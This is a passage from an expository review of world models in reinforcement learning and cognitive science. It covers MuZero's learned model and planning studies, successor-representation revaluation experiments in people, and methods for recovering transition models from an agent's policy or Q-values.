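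For a given starting state and sequence of actions, their measure compares the discounted sum of rewards from the real environment with the discounted sum of the rewards the model predicts. To evaluate a policy, they ran it in the real environment and averaged the difference over the resulting action sequences. Neither sum uses the value network, so the error comes from the model alone.

He et al. first tested the model on the policy that had collected the training data. The model's errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon increased to the number of steps used in training, which was 10 in Cart-pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. By this measure, the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

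They then tried every possible sequence of actions, 8 steps long in Cart-pole and 4 in the other environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error grew as the sequences became less likely. This trend seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agent's policy became more deterministic and its data less varied.

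No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested each saved model on the policies that the same agent followed earlier and later in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent was following when the model was saved. In Cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. These errors matter because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't show that it is better.

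In a further experiment, He and colleagues tested planning directly by running the tree search with the learned model and with the true one, with and without the policy prior. They also removed the value network and estimated the value at the end of each branch by simulating random actions.

| | Search with learned model, no prior | Search with learned model and prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Partly works, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy network alone |
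| Lunar Lander | Fails | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Fails | No better than the policy network alone |

Even where the search with the prior helped, it helped much less than the same search with the true model.

This test is harder on the model than ordinary play. The simulations could run for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, while the model had trained on 10, and it is least accurate on random actions. Some of the failures may therefore come from the long simulations rather than the unusual moves at the start of each branch. Further analysis of Cart-pole supports He and colleagues' explanation, though. With the prior, the search stayed nearer to the actions that the policy network favours, and the model's errors along its branches were smaller. The prior saves time in both AlphaZero and MuZero by narrowing the search, and in MuZero it also keeps the search to actions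 that the model predicts well.

### What planning contributes

A model that is accurate only near the current policy can still help during learning, when the agent needs many small improvements. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured this on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers let MuZero use its full search for some purposes but not others, and scored the results from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the complete program.

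| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it only looks one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes | 90.3% |
| For both purposes and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, from better targets and from data collected by a stronger player. Tasks differ much more than the median suggests, and search at test time was important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum.

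A simple search can produce this benefit. Limiting the tree to two steps during training made little difference in most tasks, and the agents performed reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated planning.

More search at test time sometimes made agents worse. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the ordinary program, which used between 10 and 150. When a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, the median score was about 2 points above the ordinary program's, so errors in the learned model probably explain the drop. Performance collapsed under breadth-first search, which expands every action without regard to the prior, even with the perfect simulator, because the value network is unreliable after actions that the policy rarely takes. He and colleagues found the same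 weakness in the dynamics network. In the full program, the prior compensates for both weaknesses.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much search helps at test time, since He and colleagues report that search beat the policy network by a wide margin throughout training. But the policy network learns to copy the search, so search may add little once training has finished. The strong Atari scores with a single simulation fit this explanation.

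Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested them in new mazes. Search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply with more. With a perfect simulator, search helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. An accurate model can't make up for a value network and a policy that don't fit the new maze.

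### What the latent states contain

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They added a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations, and trained it with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball blurred or disappeared much sooner, and the predictions became much worse beyond the five steps used in training.

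These pictures may show more visual detail than an ordinary MuZero's latent states contain. The decoder's loss also trained the latent states, so it encouraged them to keep detail that MuZero's own loss does not require. Guei and colleagues found that the decoder made little overall difference to playing strength, as Hamrick and colleagues had in a similar test, but that doesn't show that the latent states are equally detailed without it.

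Guei and colleagues mainly ask why the program plays so well with a model that drifts. Part of their answer is that tree search averages many values. In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were mostly in one direction, but they stayed within a limit. In Gomoku, the predicted values remained accurate for about ten steps after the game had ended, which limits the harm when the search continues past the end.

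The averages come from games the agent played, so they don't show whether errors also cancel out after moves it would rarely make. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but searches with thousands of simulations lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that Go benefits more from longer searches, and Hamrick and colleagues had found that too much search can hurt performance. The newer study confirms both results and links them to how well the dynamics network has learned each game.

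### Random outcomes

He and colleagues used only deterministic environments in their tests because MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, predicting a single next latent state for each action. Voelcker and colleagues proved that such a model can still get one-step values right in a stochastic environment, but this may not be enough for a deeper search.

Suppose an agent presses "start", and a machine then flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and pays 10 if the agent names it correctly. An agent that names the side it sees always earns 10. MuZero's dynamics network predicts the same latent state after "start" whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the training data come from an agent that answers at random, both answers earn 5 on average from that latent state, so a search that looks two steps ahead values the game at 5 (ignoring the discount). The search can't plan to say "heads"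 after heads and "tails" after tails, because its tree has no separate branches for the two results.

In 2021, Antonoglou and colleagues proposed Stochastic MuZero, whose model first predicts the effect of the action alone, then gives probabilities for a small set of learned chance outcomes. Each outcome has its own branch in the search tree, so in the coin game the search can choose a different answer on each branch. The program matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and still played Go at a superhuman level.

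A stochastic model is harder to train on values alone. Without Voelcker and colleagues' correction, a loss like MuZero's favours predictions that vary too little, so a model with chance outcomes may not learn their correct probabilities. Stochastic MuZero trains these probabilities with an additional loss, which compares them with the chance outcomes that another network infers from real observations.

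### Predicting the next latent state

MuZero needed 20 billion frames for its best Atari results. Many of those frames give no reward, and the value targets are noisy, so each step provides little information for training the dynamics network. To address this, Ye and colleagues added a loss in EfficientZero (2021) that compares the latent state g predicts after k imagined steps with the one h computes from the real observation k steps later. Every number in the latent state then provides a training signal, even when the reward is zero. EfficientZero exceeded average human scores on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play. Its 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, kept this loss and extended the method to continuous control.

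The added loss constrains the latent states more than MuZero's original design did, since a predicted latent state must now resemble the encoding of a real observation. The model still doesn't have to predict whole observations. If h leaves out the background of an image, g doesn't have to predict it. But h and g could also satisfy the loss by giving every observation the same latent state, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. This failure is called collapse, and methods that predict latent states usually include something to prevent it.

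Guei et al. tested the loss in Breakout and Go. In Breakout, it made the decoded images much clearer. Scores were higher with it in three of four settings (384 against 351 in one), but they see no clear trend. In Go, the loss made almost no difference to the decoded positions. Their agents had far more data than EfficientZero, so the extra signal may have mattered less. He et al. suggest that such losses could help a model generalise when data are scarce, but their experiments don't test this.

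Hu and Xu have recently argued for the opposite approach. When they trained their planner's model to match future latent states instead of future values, its success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one set of manipulation tasks and from 79.2% to zero on an image-based set, where the latent states had collapsed. Their design had none of the usual protections against collapse, so this result is weak evidence against EfficientZero, which has them and also trains on rewards and values. They also report that three existing planners that predict latent states scored zero on 12 of 13 image datasets. However, these planners search over actions directly, which proved to be a serious handicap in itself.

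Hu and Xu showed this by changing only how their own agent searches. Its policy network turns random noise into a short sequence of actions like those in the recorded data. The agent normally searches over the noise, so it considers only actions that the policy might produce. With a standard search method, the average success rate over 30 datasets was:

| What the agent searches over | Success rate |
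|---|---|
| Nothing (it follows its policy) | 28.0% |
| Actions | 10.0% |
| The policy's noise | 40.2% |

A search method designed for the noise raised the rate to 52.1%. Searching over unrestricted actions was worse than not searching at all, much as MuZero's search failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout without the policy prior. Search at test time helped far more here than in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, probably because this policy hadn't been trained to copy the results of a search. In both systems, the model helps find improvements close to the policy's current behaviour. There is much less evidence that it can evaluate very different behaviour, and Hamrick and colleagues' results on new mazes suggest that it helps little in an unfamiliar environment.

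## Revaluation experiments: which changes an agent can absorb

He and colleagues could check MuZero's model directly by comparing its predicted rewards with real ones. Psychologists who study people or rats can usually observe only their subjects' choices. In an unchanging maze, they can learn little from those choices, because a model-free agent, an SR agent and a model-based agent all end up going west. To tell them apart, experimenters use a revaluation test, in which they change something after learning and watch what the subject does next.

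How the subject finds out about the change matters. If a rat runs all the way from the start to an empty box, even a model-free learner can begin to revise its first choice. The experimenter therefore places the subject near the end of the route, lets it discover the change there, and then returns it to the start and records its first choice. The three agents should then behave as follows:

| Agent | Rewards change | Transitions change | Best policy changes |
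|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Model-based | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |

In the last column, as in Jensen's example, a large reward appears somewhere the agent could always reach but rarely went. Only the rewards have changed, but the agent has to act differently along the way to collect the new one.

Most of the evidence that people and animals plan with a model comes from experiments that change rewards, and an SR agent adapts to those changes as well as a model-based agent does. The evidence from transition changes is more limited. Russek and colleagues point out that in many detour studies the animal met the barrier on a run from the start, so an SR agent could have learned from the same run. They call the results of Tolman and Honzik's detour experiments with rats quite mixed. Another common test, contingency degradation,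 adds free rewards so that an action no longer makes much difference to the reward received. A model-free learner can pass this test by relearning the action's value.

### Two experiments with people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed two experiments to distinguish SR agents from model-based ones. The first has the same structure as the six-state example used earlier to explain the SR. Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, one leading to a larger reward than the other. They could not affect the sequence, but had to say whether each picture showed a face, a scene or an object, to keep their attention on the task.

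Each game had three phases:

- **Learning.** Participants saw both sequences from the beginning. After every five pictures, they said which of the two middle pictures they preferred. The phase ended when they had chosen the better one three times, or after 20 presentations. They then rated their preference between the two starting pictures on a continuous scale.
- **Relearning.** The sequences now began with the middle pictures. In some games the final rewards had been swapped, in others the middle pictures led to each other's endings, and in control games nothing had changed.
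- **Test.** Participants rated the starting pictures again, with up to 20 seconds to answer. The score was the shift in their rating towards the newly better start.

The researchers excluded four of the 69 recruits for not learning the task in time and seven for often misclassifying the pictures, which left 58. Each played eight games with a reward change, eight with a transition change and four control games. Ratings barely moved in the control games but moved substantially after both kinds of change, and more after reward changes than transition changes.

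The gap between reward games and transition games was modest. The average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants was about 1.3 for reward games against control games and 1.2 for transition games against control games, but only 0.4 for reward games against transition games. People adapted fairly well to new transitions, but reliably less well than to new rewards.

Even a small gap is a problem for the older theories, because any weighted average of a model-free and a model-based agent should do equally well on both tests. But a purely model-based learner could also produce the gap if it learned new transitions more slowly than new rewards. Participants reached the learning criterion no later in transition games than in reward games, which counts against this explanation. The second experiment tested it further.

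In that experiment, participants moved an avatar through the rooms of a castle. From the first room they chose between two others, each of which led to rooms with rewards. They had 39 trials to learn the castle, then nine to learn about a change, which always happened beyond the first room. They then made a single test choice from the first room. Of 115 people recruited online, 88 learned well enough to be included. Each played one game with a reward change, one with a transition change, one with a change in the best policy and one control game.

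| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of switching the first choice |
|---|---|
| Reward change against control | 22 |
| Policy change against control | 12 |
| Transition change against control | 10 |
| Reward change against transition change | 2.2 |
| Reward change against policy change | 1.9 |

The policy change is important because it required participants to learn only about rewards. Someone with a full model who was slow only at learning transitions should have handled it as well as the ordinary reward change. But participants did about as badly as they had with new transitions, as an SR predicts.

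Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine an SR with model-based computation, since a pure SR agent would have failed the transition and policy tests completely. Of their models, only a weighted average of the two agents' ratings fit the results. In the picture task, that fit is weak evidence for this particular mixture, because the model has one parameter for the overall size of the adjustment and another for the weighting, so it can match any result in which the transition score lies between zero and the reward score. The strongest evidence in the two experiments is the pattern of errors, which neither older theory predicts.

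### What replay does to the test

An SR agent can also pass the transition test without planning at the time of choice. In the six-state example, the agent failed after the passages from states 3 and 4 were swapped because it updates its row for state 1 only when it leaves state 1. But if it remembers moving from state 1 to state 3, it can apply the same update to that memory.

Suppose the rows for states 3 and 4 are already correct, η is 0.5, and the agent replays the steps from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 once each. The rows for states 1 and 2 move halfway towards their correct values, so each now contains 0.405 expected visits to state 5 and 0.405 to state 6. With rewards of 10 and 1, both starting states are worth about 4.46. A second replay of each step lowers the value of state 1 to 2.63 and raises the value of state 2 to 6.28. The agent now chooses state 2, although it hasn't returned to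 either starting state.

Russek and colleagues built an agent called SR-Dyna on this principle. It stores expected future visits to state-action pairs, and between decisions it replays remembered steps, favoring recent ones. For each replayed step, it updates these expectations as if it will next take the best action under the current rewards, even if it did something else at the time. It can therefore also absorb a change in the best policy, though in the simulated test it replayed 10,000 steps first.

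Replay can help a Q-learner in the same way, and an SR agent can also recompute its predictions from one-step transitions just before it chooses. Russek and colleagues' simulations and analysis give each version a different set of results:

| Agent | Rewards change | Transitions change | Best policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR, recomputed before each choice | Adjusts | Adjusts | Fails |
| SR with ample replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
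| SR with little replay | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Q-learner with ample replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Q-learner with little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The agent in the first row fails the last test because it recomputes M using the action probabilities from its own past behaviour.

With enough replay, a Q-learner passes every test that a planner does. Success after a transition change could therefore come from planning at the moment of choice, replay beforehand, or both. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge that the partial success they found could also come from an SR that replay had only partly updated. In the picture task, participants took longest to answer after a transition change, which suggests that they did extra computation at the test. But 20 seconds is long enough for either replay or planning.

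A store of remembered transitions contains much the same information as a transition table, so replay doesn't show that an agent can do without knowledge of what follows each action. Like Dyna, the agent may use this knowledge before it has to choose.

### Predictions in the hippocampus

Researchers have also looked for the SR in the brain, mainly in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The hippocampus contains place cells, which are each most active when the animal is in a particular location. On the SR account, a place cell's activity reflects how much the animal expects to visit that location, not just whether it is there now.

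In the original six-state example, the entries of M for visits to state 5 are 0.81 from state 1, 0.9 from state 3 and 1 from state 5. A cell that encoded these entries would differ from one that encoded only location in two ways. It would be active well before the animal reached state 5, and increasingly active as it got closer. Its activity would also depend on the animal's habits, because M is specific to a policy.

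Momennejad and colleagues note that an SR defined over space reproduces many properties of place cells in rodents. The SR also accounts for some similarities between patterns of activity in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex when people watch sequences of pictures. According to the theory, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, provide a compressed version of the SR that filters out noise and helps the animal plan on a larger scale.

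This makes it more plausible that the brain stores long-run predictions, but it doesn't show that choices depend on them. A brain with a one-step model could also compute expected visits and use them for something else, such as memory. It is also uncertain where an SR that guides choice would be located. Russek and colleagues consider the prefrontal cortex a candidate, partly because some of its areas represent actions as well as states.

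### A larger study with different results

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online study, based on the castle task, that tested whether heavy drinkers rely more on an SR. The analysis covered the choices of 520 people. The best comparison with the 2017 experiments comes from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash.

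The apartment had ten states in five stages. Participants had 24 trials to learn the best path, the first four of them with forced choices that covered every path. Nine relearning trials followed, all starting in the third stage, and then five test trials from the beginning. As in 2017, participants adjusted more often after a reward change than after a transition change, but this time the gap was far wider. Two other results did not match those of 2017:

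| | Momennejad and colleagues, castle task | Musial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a transition change | Switched more than in the control game | Switched no more than in the control condition |
| After a policy change | Worse than after a reward change | About as good as after a reward change |

A standard SR agent should fail the policy test and a standard model-based agent should pass the transition test, so neither behaves like this. A model-based learner that is slow to pick up new transitions does fit, although the policy change had seemed to rule out that explanation in 2017.

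Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which people learn an SR for random behaviour during the forced choices and then keep it fixed. Such an SR includes places that a sensible policy would avoid. In Jensen's example, with an SR learned from random moves, a new reward of 100 could add as much as 50 to the value of going left, instead of at most 5. The agent can therefore notice new rewards off its usual path, but it still misses new transitions.

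Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), a simplified random-policy SR averaged 141.3 and the model-based learner 148.3, each with a standard error of nearly 6. Adding a model-free component to the simplified SR improved its score to 129.3. These models were not part of the preregistered plan, and they depend on extra assumptions about when people stop updating their predictions. Musial and colleagues say that the data can't clearly distinguish the two explanations.

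They also argue from response times. Participants answered in 529 milliseconds on average after a transition change, against 576 after a reward change and 596 after a policy change. They reason that a planner would have to work through its model in every case, so it shouldn't be fastest after a transition change. But a planner who had barely registered the new transitions would see little reason to reconsider and might repeat an earlier choice. In the 2017 picture task, where people did adapt to new transitions, they answered most slowly after a transition change.

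In their simulations of this task, SR agents showed the expected pattern only if they discounted the future steeply. With weaker discounting, they failed every test. A person who fails to show the pattern may therefore still be using an SR.

People's strategies also seem to depend on the situation. In a virtual bar, where the reward was drinks, both heavy and light drinkers appeared to rely more on model-free learning than they did in the apartment. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, found a mixture of SR and model-based learning that varied from person to person. They then changed how useful stored long-run predictions were in the task, and participants relied less on the SR when it was less useful. Results from one task are therefore hard to generalise to how people learn, or even to how the same person would behave in another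 task.

### Planners that save effort

The usual comparison assumes that a model-based agent recomputes everything before each choice. A person with an accurate model might plan less thoroughly and could then make some of the errors that psychologists attribute to an SR.

An agent can save effort by looking one step ahead and using stored values from there. Russek and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people sometimes do this, although the same work shows that they can also plan further. In Russek and colleagues' simulated mazes, such an agent failed all the revaluation tests. In the 2017 picture task, it would pass both the reward and the transition test, because relearning gives it up-to-date values for the middle pictures. It therefore can't explain why people did worse with transitions, but it could explain much of the success that Momennejad and colleagues attribute to model-based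 computation. In the five-stage apartment, one step from the start leads only to states with outdated values, so the participants who adjusted there must have used more than one-step lookahead.

A planner could also remember the routes it found earlier and only re-score them when rewards change. It would adapt to new rewards along those routes, but would miss new transitions, and new rewards off those routes, until it searched again. The SR succeeds and fails in the same cases. In a deterministic environment, a remembered route and a row of M list the same future states, so an agent's choices in these tests can't show which of the two it uses.

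Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, discuss the related idea that an animal could plan over whole chains of actions that it has learned to perform as units. They suggest using the exact path an animal takes to distinguish this from an SR. In one task, rats run along a central track and then turn left or right for food, under a rule that changes without warning. If the rats plan with chains, they should develop a different habitual path along the track for each rule. If they use an SR, their path there should stay the same, because the transitions along the track are equally reliable under every rule.

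There is also direct evidence against the SR as a full account. Russek and colleagues report that Simon and Daw compared the SR with ordinary model-based learning on people's choices in a spatial maze that kept changing, and that the SR fitted poorly. They suggest that the brain may use different methods for different problems, with something like tree search for chess or mazes. They also doubt that replay alone could tell people whether they would like something new, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Most people can guess, even though they have no memories of eating it to replay.

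### Measurements that would separate more

Skilled performance in a stable environment is poor evidence of a model, because all three agents can learn to perform equally well. A targeted change gives better evidence, mostly when the subject fails to adapt. A subject that adapts to new rewards but not to new transitions isn't behaving like a pure Q-learner, with or without replay, or like a planner that has learned the new transitions and recomputes fully. A subject that adapts to every change might be almost any agent with enough replay. Before drawing strong conclusions from a failure, the experimenter has to check that the subject learned about the change where it happened, for example with questions like those about the middle pictures.

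Controlling when the subject can compute would help to separate planning from replay. On Russek and colleagues' account, shortening the rest periods or filling them with a distracting task should leave an SR agent able to adjust only to reward changes, and a replaying Q-learner unable to adjust to any change. A planner would be unaffected. Time pressure at the moment of choice should instead harm the planner, but not the other two if they had already had time for replay. Earlier studies have tested parts of this. In one, a distracting task at the moment of choice did not affect people's adjustment to new rewards, as expected of an SR agent, but the same task would be more informative after a transition change.

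Response times can be informative within a task as well as after a change. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* describes a virtual museum whose rooms form wings. Rooms in the same wing lead to similar places, so an SR groups them and can predict slower responses when people cross between wings. The SR also predicts that people will partly transfer the value of one room to others in its wing, which an ideal planner would not do.

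Recordings of replay could show when the brain does the updating, though so far they don't clearly favour one account. Disrupting the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay slows rats' learning in mazes, but Russek and colleagues point out that it would also slow a Q-learner that uses replay. According to *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, Eldar and colleagues (2020) measured replay in people during two-minute rests, some of them after changes in rewards and transitions. Participants who adapted more flexibly replayed less during these rests. If replay at rest were the main source of flexibility, more flexible people should replay more, unless they do their updating during the task.

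Russek and colleagues propose measuring people's predictions more directly, using pictures from categories that produce distinct brain activity, such as faces and scenes. A scan at the start of a sequence could then show which future states a person expects. After a transition change, an outdated SR should still produce activity for the old ending. Longer sequences would make this test stronger, because a person who looks only a step or two ahead could no longer reach the states whose values relearning had updated.

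## Whether the agent computes with the recovered model

Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can compute a transition model from the choices of an agent that is competent at enough goals, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* describes how to compute one from Q-values. An agent can have a recoverable model without using it. An outsider could work out from the Q-values of the Q-learner in the first maze that the door worked 80% of the time, but the Q-learner itself only compared two numbers when it was in the hall.

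### Inverting a successor representation

The SR makes a good test case because one can recover a whole transition model from it and also list everything the agent computes. If the agent keeps a separate row M(s,a,·) for each state and first action, then

M(s,a,·) = e_s + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) M(s',·),

where e_s is a list of zeros with a 1 for state s, and the sum runs over next states. That sum is the row of probabilities P(·|s,a) multiplied by the matrix M, so

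P(·|s,a) = (M(s,a,·) − e_s) M^-1 / γ.

M always has an inverse, because it is the inverse of I − γP^π. An accurate SR for a single policy therefore contains the probabilities for every action, including actions the policy never takes, provided the agent has learned their rows. To choose an action, the agent multiplies expected visits by rewards and takes the action with the highest total, without ever inverting M.

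In the six-state example, the agent has no choices after the start, so one row per state is enough. Before any change, subtracting e_1 from the row for state 1 leaves 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 5. This is 0.9 times the row for state 3, so the formula gives a probability of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 3.

Now swap the transitions as before, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5, and let the agent relearn only those two rows. The same formula gives:

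| Transitions from state 1 | To state 1 | To state 3 | To state 5 | To state 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, before and after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered before the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Recovered after the swap, valid probabilities only | 0.346 | 0.257 | 0.397 | 0 |

The numbers in the third row add up to 1, and they reproduce the agent's outdated value for state 1, since 0.9 × (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 × 1) = 8.1. But one of them is −0.9, which can't be a probability. In the row for state 1, the path still ends in state 5, while in the row for state 3 it ends in state 6, so no transition model matches both rows.

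*Inverting the Bellman Equation* calls such results pseudo-world models and suggests restricting the procedure to valid probabilities. The last row of the table shows the closest least-squares fit under that restriction. The fitted model looks like an ordinary transition model, but it describes neither the old environment nor the new one, and it hides the contradiction in what the agent has stored.

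An agent that recomputed its values from one transition model couldn't end up with this contradiction, because a new entry for state 3 would change the value of state 1 the next time it planned. A clearly negative "probability" is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't compute this way, unless errors in learning explain it. But a valid result isn't evidence that the agent plans with a model, because if it walks both paths until every row is correct, the inversion yields a perfect model again, even though the agent still only multiplies visits by rewards.

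### What the outside procedure contributes

In Richens and colleagues' procedure, the outsider also does most of the computing. Suppose the first maze restarts in the hall after each episode. The outsider gives the agent the goal of choosing "west" 100 times and either reaching the west room at most r times or reaching it more than r times. The agent's first action shows which of the two it is pursuing. A competent agent pursues "more than r" when r is well below 80 and "at most r" when r is well above 80. The outsider tries different values of r, finds that the agent switches near 80, and concludes that the door works about 80% of the time.

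Each of the agent's answers is only a choice between two courses of action. The agent may have computed them all from a stored 0.8, or it may have looked each one up in a long table of goals and actions. The procedure's only input is the policy, so it returns the same model for a planner and a table that make the same choices. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but "not its specific use".

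The best argument for going further is that a table covering every goal would be enormous, so a network with limited capacity might do better to store the transitions once and work out what each goal requires. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that training on varied tasks could produce an implicit model, because the same knowledge helps with all of them. This makes the table implausible, but planning is not the only alternative. A forward-backward representation also serves a whole family of rewards, and it never looks up a one-step transition when it acts.

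The outsider also needs to know a good deal in advance. To ask about the door, someone must already have divided the world into a hall, a west room and an east room, and must be able to give the agent goals in those terms. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state, and extracting a model from Q-values requires the reward functions as well. The recovered model uses the outsider's states, whether or not anything in the agent corresponds to them. Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together.

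*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) more sharply separates the information an optimal policy carries about the environment from the mechanism that produces the policy. It considers an outsider who knows the reward function but nothing about the transitions, and who treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are m^n deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/m^n of them, which is exactly n log m bits of information.

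With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 200 bits, far too little to determine 40,000 transition probabilities. A table of the policy also takes exactly 200 bits, two for the best action in each state. Every bit of that table is information about the environment, yet the table computes nothing. Harwood and colleagues say that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal model. Richens and colleagues get far more information out of an agent because they query it about many goals, but this still doesn't show what mechanism the agent uses.

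### The environment's transitions and the agent's own

Even if an agent has an internal model, the recovered model may differ from it. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment, so the recovered model describes, within some error, how that environment behaves. They also give a variant that recovers the model the agent itself uses, which they call its subjective model. This variant measures success by the subjective model's predictions instead of by real outcomes. For every goal, the agent's policy must have a predicted chance of success at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve in that model, where δ is between 0 and 1.

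The procedure stays the same, and only the interpretation of its result changes. Suppose the door works 80% of the time, but the agent in the maze switches between the two courses of action near r = 50. The procedure then returns about 0.5. This is a poor estimate of the door's reliability because the agent isn't competent. When r is 60, for example, it pursues "at most 60", which almost never happens with this door. If the agent meets the variant's assumption, however, 0.5 is the probability in its own model. If it meets neither assumption, 0.5 only summarises its choices.

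The variant can't show that an agent has a model, since it starts by assuming one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their result to older representation theorems such as Savage's, which derive beliefs and preferences that would explain an agent's choices. They note that such theorems may assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Their variant requires less than Savage's theorem, since it uses only the agent's policy rather than a ranking of all its options and tolerates some inconsistency. But its assumption can still fail completely. After the swap in the six-state example, the SR agent's rows are inconsistent with each other, so it has no single subjective model to recover.

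### Information that the agent cannot use

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* describes an experiment in which an agent's network learned Q-values for moving the tip of Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to four positions. The researchers extracted a transition model from those Q-values and trained new policies inside it. These policies were close to optimal for goals the agent had never trained on, including turning the joints at a given speed. The Q-values evidently contained enough information to reach such goals, but the agent had no way to pursue them.

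The agent's failure to use the information for new goals doesn't show how it pursues its old ones, even though the model looks like one that the agent contains but doesn't use. The agent's network had learned to respond only to its four training goals, so it couldn't have accepted a goal about speed even if it had internally planned its route to those four positions.

The Q-values themselves are better evidence. Their normalised squared error was 0.57, while that of the extracted model was 0.00012. The two errors aren't on the same scale, but the gap is hard to explain if the agent computed its Q-values by planning with that model, since the researchers' own planner used it to find nearly optimal policies. More likely, the agent learned rough Q-values by trial and error, and these happen to constrain the transitions tightly.

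### How much comes from the extraction method

Because the Q-values were so poor, some of the nearly perfect model's accuracy may come from other sources. The extraction method was given the reward functions and the fact that each action has only one outcome. The network that represented the model also started close to predicting that nothing changes, which is a very good first guess in a simulation with short time steps, and learned corrections to that prediction.

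The researchers also used MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. The car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and changes by at most 0.07 per step. If one normalises by the variance of the positions, with the states spread evenly, predicting that the car never moves gives a squared error of only about 0.006. The extracted models had overall errors of about 0.007, so under that normalisation a low error is weak evidence that a model captures how the car moves. The plans are better evidence, because nobody could find a route up the hill using a model in which the car stands still.

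The researchers compared models extracted from two MountainCar agents, one trained on positions and the other on speeds. The models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true transitions. The paper presents this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models must then share most of their error. The extraction is an obvious possible source of that error, because it used the same starting guess and training procedure for both agents.

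In grid environments, the researchers gave the procedure some of the transition information more directly. One test used a "windy" version of Four Rooms, with 68 squares, where a move can go sideways. The researchers told the procedure that the next square must be the present one or one of its four neighbours, which cut the unknown probabilities for each action from 68 to 5. As the paper correctly notes, this doesn't reveal how likely each outcome is, but knowing which squares an action can reach is already a large part of a model of a grid. In the version without wind, the researchers gave each square its own small random penalty so that the procedure could tell squares apart by their values. In a third version, some squares teleported the agent to a random place in another room. The procedure had no list of possible next squares in that version, but 20 goals were still enough for nearly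 optimal plans.

The Q-values must contribute as well. In Reacher, the researchers trained ten agents at each of 42 network sizes and extracted a model from each agent with the same method. Agents that earned more reward almost always gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The starting guess can't explain this correlation because it was the same for every agent. Model error also fell as performance improved during training, so the early agents served as a rough control. Good Q-values therefore contain a lot of information about transitions, although the absolute accuracy of an extracted model overstates how much.

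### Model-free networks that plan

Some model-free networks seem to plan. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such puzzles. It has three layers, each with its own memory, and runs them three times before every move. The network has no built-in model or search procedure and learns only from reward.

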